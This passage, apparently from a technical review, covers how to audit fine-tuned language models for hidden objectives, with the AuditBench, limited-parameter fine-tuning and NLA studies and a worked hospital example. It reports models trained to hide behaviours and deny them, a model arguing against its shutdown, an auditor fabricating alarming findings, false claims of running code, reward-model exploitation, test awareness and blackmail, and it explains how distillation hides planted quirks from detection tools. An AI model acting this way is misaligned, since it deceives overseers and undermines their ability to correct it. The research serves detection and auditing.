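The same quirk could be easy or hard to find depending on how the model had learned it, and which training methods made it hardest to find varied with the quirk, the tool and the model. Most consistently, building the quirk into the original preference training made it hard to detect. With oracles and steering, models trained this way were almost always the hardest or second hardest to interpret. Shuffling the training data made little difference, so the variation between training methods is unlikely to be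 random.

Adding unrelated data did not reliably hide the quirks. In eight comparisons with activation oracles on OLMo, it lowered accuracy substantially in two, raised it substantially in two and changed it little in four. This seems to contradict the earlier mixing experiment, but Szablewski and colleagues kept the strength of the behaviour constant, while the earlier study kept the number of fine-tuning documents constant and let the strength vary. The tools and models also differed. Adding unrelated data is therefore a less dependable way to make realistic model organisms than the first experiment suggested.

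Distillation hid the quirks much more effectively. Szablewski and colleagues had their organisms write ordinary-looking answers and trained 96 clean models on answers from these or from teachers that merely had instructions to show the quirk. Each student had a different architecture from its teacher. The oracles identified the quirk this often:

| How the model learned the quirk | Oracle accuracy |
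|---|---|
| directly, average of the trained organisms | 41.1% |
| directly, built into the original preference training | 10.8% |
| from a teacher trained on example conversations | 28.9% |
| from a teacher trained on synthetic documents | 21.7% |
| from a teacher trained on preference pairs | 5.6% |

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that artificial training data leaves a stylistic mark on the teacher model, and that a student model trained only on the teacher's normal answers doesn't acquire it. If so, some interpretability methods have been detecting the style of the training data as much as the behaviour. The result also matters in practice because developers often use distillation.

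The study is limited to models of about a billion parameters and benign quirks, and its most realistic method changes only one stage of training. Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviours introduced earlier in training to be even harder to find. They also found that tools generally did better when they had a reference model to subtract, but they often failed even then.

Adding clean data to harmful fine-tuning data can also make a model more misaligned. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on examples of cheating at programming tasks, each with an instruction that its only goal was to pass the grading script. When given that instruction, the trained model gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, about as often as before training. When they mixed in clean examples without the instruction, so that the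 cheating examples made up 20% of the data, the rate with the instruction rose to 16%. The rate under an ordinary assistant prompt did not change.

The explanation resembles the one for emergent misalignment that appears only with a cue. The clean examples contain the task without the bad behaviour, so the model associates the behaviour with the instruction instead of the task. Someone who inspected either set of examples alone would miss the danger, and a comparison on ordinary text is unlikely to show it.

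Suppose a medical model was fine-tuned on millions of varied documents, a few of which favour one manufacturer's drug. Diff Mining might list "patient" among the most increased tokens in 60% of its 30,000 contexts, or 18,000 times. If the drug's name is listed only in the 1% of contexts that concern prescriptions, it would appear 300 times and could easily rank below hundreds of ordinary medical words. The auditor would then learn that the model had trained on medicine, but would learn nothing about the drug.

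The drug's name would be more likely to appear if the auditor ran the comparison on questions about prescriptions, just as using Spanish text helped reveal the colour words. Subtracting a reference model that shares the medical training would also help, such as another medical derivative of the same base or a clean model trained to imitate the suspect. The first method requires a guess about where the problem lies, and the second a guess about which changes are harmless. An unexpected drug name would give the auditor a specific lead to test in conversation with the model, but medical vocabulary alone would reveal little about hidden objectives.

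## Auditing a fine-tuned derivative

An audit has to end in a claim about what a model does. To get there from a list of suspicious words, an auditor has to form a hypothesis, test it and decide when to stop looking. Developers increasingly give this work to agents, language models that can question the target model and use tools. Experiments with these agents show which tools help an auditor who doesn't know what to look for.

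### An investigator agent and 56 models

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattery, appear in many ordinary answers, while others, such as a secret loyalty to one country, may appear only in particular contexts. The researchers taught each behaviour either with 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or with 40,000 synthetic documents about invented evaluations in which the assistant had shown it. The resulting models often admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, using either supervised fine-tuning or KTO. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of behaviour, teaching method and method of suppressing confessions.

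The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any of the ten was right. Each of the 13 set-ups had 16 runs per model:

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| none | 35.5% |
| steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing agent | 30.9% |
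| many prefilled answers | 51.6% |
| many sampled user messages | 53.2% |
| many text completions | 58.0% |

In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message, and in text completion it continues raw text with no chat format. These techniques did not help when the agent ran them itself, with success rates of 34.5% to 35.0%, but they did help when a second language model wrote a varied set of prompts, ran them all and gave the agent the results.

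Tools that read or change activations did less well. On models trained on documents and then fine-tuned against confessing, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on demonstrations, they made almost no difference. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any kind of model. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence in a separate test and still not help the agent. Sometimes the agent neglected the tool, couldn't pick out the relevant results, or failed to turn them into a hypothesis.

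The models trained on documents were much easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations. Text completion found the behaviour in 87% of runs on document-trained models fine-tuned against confessing and 83% of runs on those trained with KTO. It helped only modestly on demonstration-trained models, and KTO removed most of that benefit. The document-trained models also confessed more readily, even after training against it. A plausible reason is that they had read descriptions of the behaviour, so a raw text prompt could lead them to continue one, while the demonstration-trained models had only practised it. A commercial derivative trained on example answers is probably closer to the demonstration-trained models.

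Average success rates can also hide that different tools help with different behaviours. The Petri summaries lowered the overall rate, but the agent recognised excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs with them, compared with 17 without. They made it worse at recognising a behaviour concerning animal welfare, which it did in 37 runs with them and 60 without. Auditors therefore have a reason to use several tools even if one has the best average.

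All 56 models had something to find, so these rates don't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a harmless model. Allowing ten guesses also makes success easier, since a real auditor would still have to work out which guess was right. None of the 13 set-ups let the agent compare a model with its base model.

### Training auditors without rewarding false alarms

Rosu and Wang (2026) ran into the problem of false accusations in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, when they trained Haiku 4.5 to investigate models whose system prompts contained a hidden behaviour. They first rewarded it for findings that looked concerning, then for reaching the right conclusion. Under these rewards, it learned to manufacture alarming results or state conclusions it had not established.

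A third reward worked better. A judge compared two investigations of the same target and rewarded the better one, and half of each training batch taught the auditor not to raise false alarms. The trained Haiku scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. It also scored 99.6% for avoiding false positives, which Rosu and Wang found required including harmless targets in training.

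The auditor also came to rely on controlled experiments rather than on pressing for a confession. It varied the framing of a request and compared the target's responses. The realism score of its scenarios rose from 4.6 to 14.0, slightly above Opus 4.6's 13.1 but still low. Low realism matters because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

The skills carried over to AuditBench's fine-tuned models. But the quality score measures how good the investigation was, not the share of behaviours it found. A near-perfect false-positive score on targets like those in training also doesn't guarantee few false positives on a medical model with unusual but legitimate behaviours.

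### Testing a suspicion by fine-tuning

Some hidden behaviours appear only in contexts the auditor won't think of. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tried to find them without the context. They fine-tune a copy of the model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, but update only a randomly chosen fraction p of the trainable weights. A model that already has the behaviour in some contexts should need less training to show it everywhere. They measure

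R = (behaviour score after training a fraction p) / (behaviour score after training all the weights).

If a model scores 3.2 after training 5% of the weights and 5 after training all of them, R is 0.64. The idea is consistent with the two-weight network, where a feature that already had a detector needed only a new readout. However, the experiments measure behaviour, not features.

An auditor has to try several values of p, because with too few weights the model learns nothing, and with too many every model learns the behaviour and the difference disappears. Useful values usually lay between 3% and 25%.

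In the first test, five versions of Qwen3-8B misbehaved only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review their answers. One ignored flaws in the user's reasoning, for instance, and another argued against its own shutdown. Ten kinds of prefilling and role-play attack could not distinguish these models from five well-behaved controls, but limited-parameter fine-tuning distinguished all five. When the researchers dropped the controls and trained each model on all five behaviours, every model except the one that had learned to leave tasks unfinished learned its own hidden behaviour most readily.

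Kane and colleagues then tested seven of AuditBench's smaller models, based on Qwen3-14B, with examples that were only related to the hidden behaviour. For a model with planted scepticism about AI regulation, they used answers that favoured deploying powerful AI quickly. All seven learned faster than the unmodified Qwen3-14B. The researchers had selected these models partly because their behaviours were clear before the test, which makes the perfect score less impressive.

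The method also worked on a flaw nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it cannot run. Ordinary test prompts did not reveal this, and only a large search had found prompts that triggered it. With 5% of the weights trained, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for both lashing out at the user and recommending hard drugs, which the search had not found.

An auditor still has to suspect something to write the examples. Testing only a few control behaviours also can't show how often a harmless model would learn a behaviour quickly for an unrelated reason. Kane and colleagues did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit.

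### Turning activations into text

*Natural language autoencoders* (NLAs) need neither a base model nor a specific suspicion. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* receives one activation h and writes a short description z. The *reconstructor* receives only z and tries to recover h. Training minimises

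L = average of ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖².

Both copies are first trained on summaries written by another language model, because without this step the verbaliser produces nonsense. Reinforcement learning then rewards descriptions that allow the activations to be reconstructed more accurately. The finished NLAs recovered 60% to 80% of their variance.

The loss does not require the description to be true. The verbaliser often invents details, such as a quotation that is not in the text, although false details usually concern the right subject. Claims about general themes were more accurate than specific ones, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. An auditor can check statements about the prompt against the prompt itself, but cannot check statements about what the model believes this way. The researchers therefore use the descriptions to form hypotheses and test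 them by other means.

In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, this approach helped explain several oddities:

- An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned a Russian-speaking user long before the answer began, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They found examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.
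- The model reported 491 as the result of a calculation, although a rigged tool had returned 492. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand. A separate analysis of SAE features supported this.
- The descriptions indicated that the model suspected a test when its written answer gave no hint of this. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives rates of 26% on a popular coding benchmark and under 1% in ordinary use.

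The last result matters for every behavioural audit, because a good score may reflect how a model behaves when it classifies a prompt as a test. The percentages are useful mainly for comparisons, since a rate of 26% does not mean that the model assigns a 26% probability to being tested. Making test prompts more realistic tended to lower the percentages, and steering the model towards test awareness raised them.

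Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used as a benchmark a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on the same kind of invented research about reward models as the Llama model that Diff Mining examined. An auditing agent had to discover that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited documented errors in reward models. Without access to the training data, the agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. The SAE had a latent for chocolate in recipes but none for the motive that connected the habits. The NLA helped agents find this motive but did not significantly increase the number of habits they found.

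Two details limit what an auditor can expect. The researchers built this NLA from copies of the suspect model, so it started with that model's knowledge of the invented research. It also read a layer just before the middle of the network, and NLAs that read a later layer mentioned individual habits but not the motive.

The compute that NLAs require is another obstacle. The reinforcement learning for a 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 graphics processors, and every activation requires about 500 tokens of output. An auditor could reuse an existing NLA if it transferred well between fine-tunes of the same model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report good transfer but did not study it carefully.

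*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so monitors that only read text may miss more. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but its interpretability team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An outside auditor with less access has no reason to trust them more.

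### Tracing behaviour to real training data

Planted behaviours have a known cause, but an unwanted behaviour in a real derivative may come from data that its developers thought was good. The interpretability company Goodfire studied this in models from Ai2, a research institute that publishes its models with their training data, intermediate versions and training recipes.

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) ran pairs of preferred and rejected answers through a model and used SAE features to find concepts that were systematically more common in the preferred ones. Preference training should strengthen these concepts. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that the predictions explained about 90% of the variance in what DPO changed.

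The main dataset, Dolci, had about 260,000 pairs. Training on it improved general performance but made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Part of the cause was a group of pairs in which the request was presented as fiction and the preferred answer complied. Goodfire also found that the models learned to give more links on sensitive topics, almost all of them invented, and to praise users for nonsensical ideas about physics. A general test of sycophancy had shown almost no change because the flattery appeared only in that narrow context.

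One way to fix such a problem is to change the reward:

r′ = r − λs,

where r is the original reward, s is the strength of the unwanted concept in the answer, and λ sets the size of the correction. Suppose an answer full of links has a reward of 3 and an equally useful one without links has a reward of 1. If s is 2 for the first and 0 for the second, setting λ to 1 gives both a reward of 1, and training no longer favours links. Debugging the data prevented the loss of refusals while keeping a similar gain in performance. The interventions only partly reduced the invented links and could not fully remove the flattery about physics.

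This kind of tracing requires the training data, and even a vendor who inspects that data may be unable to remove a trait by deleting examples. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* investigated traits Gemini 3 Flash had after supervised fine-tuning. The model sometimes denied that the year was 2026, and it resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test.

The researchers trained the pretrained model on 10,000 prompts from Ai2's data and varied only the teacher model that wrote the answers. Both traits, confusion about the year and blackmail, persisted with answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro but largely disappeared with answers from models outside the Gemini family. Replacing Gemini's answers to the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date removed the confusion about the year, but deleting those prompts had almost no effect. The same was true of blackmail and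 the 540 prompts that involved role-play. Gemini's remaining answers were apparently enough to pass on each trait.

These results are preliminary and cover one model family, but other work lends them some support. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports that many behaviours in a fine-tuned OLMo model returned even after training on only the coding or reasoning examples, with refusal the main exception. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* attributes most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together, rather than to later stages such as reinforcement learning.

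An auditor should ask the vendor which model wrote the training answers, and test that model for the trait being audited too. A vendor's statement that it removed all bad examples is weak evidence by itself. It is even weaker if the answers came from a model with a hidden trait, because distillation, or training on another model's answers, has made planted behaviours harder for interpretability tools to find.

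### Capabilities and objectives

Auditors need different evidence for a model's capabilities than for its objectives. A *capability* is something the model can do, and an *objective*, in the broad sense used here, is something it tends to bring about across different situations.

Training can improve a capability without creating new features, by strengthening existing ones or teaching the model to use them at better moments. This seems to have happened in the small reasoning model that improved at competition mathematics. The auditor should therefore measure capabilities directly, by giving the original and fine-tuned models the same tasks with good instructions, the relevant tools and several attempts.

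A high score proves the model has the capability, but a low score is harder to interpret. The model may lack the knowledge, may have learned to suppress it, or may be deliberately underperforming. If training has only suppressed the knowledge, as in most of the unlearned models Shone and Dunlap studied, a model could fail every question on a test and still contain the answers.

Brief further training can help separate these cases if the auditor gives a control model the same training. Suppose 100 harmless examples in the test's format raise the derivative's score from 20% to 70%. If a similar model that never learned the subject rises to only 30%, most of the derivative's gain must come from knowledge it already had. If the derivative's score does not rise, the result is inconclusive, because more or better examples might still raise it.

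To test what objective a model has, an auditor must vary the circumstances. A medical model that recommends one company's drug in a single case may be right. The auditor can change the price, the side effects, the patient's allergies and the available alternatives, and see whether the recommendation depends on the medical facts or on the company. A persistent preference for the company's drug would be good evidence of a bias, but it would not show whether anyone intended it. It also would not show whether the bias came from the base model unless the auditor compared the two models.

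### What each level of access allows

| Access | Possible checks | What the auditor cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Both sets of weights | differences in weights, activations and outputs, inherited probes, limited-parameter fine-tuning with the base as a control | changes that look like ordinary specialisation, and triggers nobody tries |
| Derivative's weights only | new probes, SAEs, steering, NLAs, text completion, limited-parameter fine-tuning against similar models | which features and behaviours the fine-tuning added |
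| Outputs only | questioning by people or agents, comparison with another model's answers | what the model represents but does not express |

The boundaries between the levels are not strict. A service that returns logits for both models allows Diff Mining, and one that lets customers fine-tune its models could in principle offer limited-parameter fine-tuning without releasing weights. But an ordinary chat service may not allow prefilling or raw text completion, which were among the most useful techniques in AuditBench.

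Auditors who can see only the models' outputs can run the original model and the derivative on thousands of prompts and ask another language model to describe the systematic differences. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found that an improved version of this approach performed about as well as an SAE-based method. Such a comparison can reveal that a derivative has become more deferential or gives shorter warnings, but it can't find a difference that none of the prompts brings out.

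Access to weights is most valuable when it gives auditors a lead they would miss by questioning the model. In AuditBench, agents that only varied prompts and answer formats beat agents with SAEs. The NLA benchmark had the opposite result, because the hidden motive was hard to infer from the behaviours alone.

### A hospital audits a medical model

Suppose a hospital receives an 8-billion-parameter model that will answer doctors' questions about drugs. The vendor supplies the weights and names a public chat model as the base, but does not release the training data.

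**Confirming the base.** The hospital compares the derivative's weights with those of the named base and a few other models of the same shape. A real derivative should be much closer to its own base than to the others. If the attention weights match but the MLP neurons do not, someone may have reordered the neurons, and the hospital should try to realign them and ask why. A good match justifies using the base as a reference, but it does not show that the base is free of problems, because subtracting the base hides any problem the derivative inherited from it.

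**Ordinary tests.** Next, the hospital gives both models questions from its own practice, in the format its doctors will use, along with tests of refusal and truthfulness. It should not assume that the medical model is better, since UltraMedical was worse than its base at identifying medical jargon. If 300 randomly chosen prescription questions produce no dangerous answers, the hospital can be 95% confident that the true rate on questions like these is below about 1%. At 10,000 questions a month, that could still mean up to about 100 dangerous answers. The 1% limit doesn't apply to kinds of questions missing from the sample.

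**Looking for differences.** The hospital then runs Diff Mining and ADL on general text, prescription questions and administrative notes. If one manufacturer's name appears near the top of the results, that would justify investigating further but not yet making an accusation, because the company may simply make many common drugs.

Amplifying the difference between the models' logits may bring out rare bad answers. Goodfire's *Model diff amplification* describes this for a small Llama model trained on mixtures of good and bad medical advice, where misbehaviour was otherwise hard to observe. An amplified answer only suggests a possible problem, so the hospital still has to find out whether the derivative ever gives that answer without amplification.

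**Inherited probes.** If a probe for harmful requests came with the base model and still works on the derivative, the hospital can use it to flag such requests, but not as evidence that the derivative will refuse them.

**An investigator agent.** The hospital lets an agent question the model with automatically generated prefills and text completions. Suppose the hospital initially puts a 10% probability on the model having a hidden behaviour. Suppose also that the agent would detect such a behaviour 58% of the time, the success rate of the best set-up in AuditBench, and would report a problem in 5% of clean models. A report of a problem would raise the probability to 56%, and a clean report would lower it to 4.7%. With AuditBench's basic success rate of 35.5%, a clean report would lower it only to 7%.

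These figures are probably optimistic, because AuditBench counts an audit as a success if any one of ten guesses is correct. Repeating the audit is of limited help, because every run may fail for the same reason if the model's behaviour depends on an unusual cue.

**A specific suspicion.** If the manufacturer's name keeps appearing, the hospital can write 200 answers that blatantly favour that company and use them for limited-parameter fine-tuning of both models. The derivative might learn the bias faster simply because it knows more about drugs, so the hospital should also write 200 answers that favour a rival. Suppose that at p = 10% the results are:

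| Model | R, suspected company | R, rival company |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Derivative | 0.65 | 0.15 |

This pattern would be strong enough evidence for the hospital to reject the model or demand an explanation from the vendor. If the derivative had scored 0.65 for both companies, its medical training would be the more likely cause. If it had scored 0.15 for both, the hospital could worry less about this bias, but not about others.

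If some answers remain unexplained, the hospital could try reading the model's activations with a public NLA built for the base model, if one exists. Repeated mentions of the company in the NLA's output, on prompts that do not name the company, would support the suspicion. A lack of mentions would be only weak evidence against it, because the NLA in Anthropic's benchmark was built from the suspect model itself, while this one would be built for the base model.

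The derivative may also have capabilities the hospital does not want, such as writing malicious code, even if it does poorly on a coding test. If it has access to patient records or other systems, the hospital should limit what it can do with them rather than rely on the fact that it seems unable to write such code.

If every check finds no problems, the hospital could reasonably use the model for the tested kinds of question, with a doctor reviewing its recommendations. But the hospital could not conclude that the model has no hidden objective. The checks could have missed a bias that appears only for a rare combination of diagnosis and drug, or only after a secret phrase. They could also have missed a bias that the model acquired from its teacher along with millions of ordinary medical answers.

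The vendor could reduce this uncertainty by naming the teacher, giving the auditors access to the training data, or supplying an earlier version of the model that already had the general medical training, which would be a closer reference than the base model. The hospital should also keep a sample of real questions and answers and repeat the comparison on them, because doctors will soon ask things that the auditors did not.
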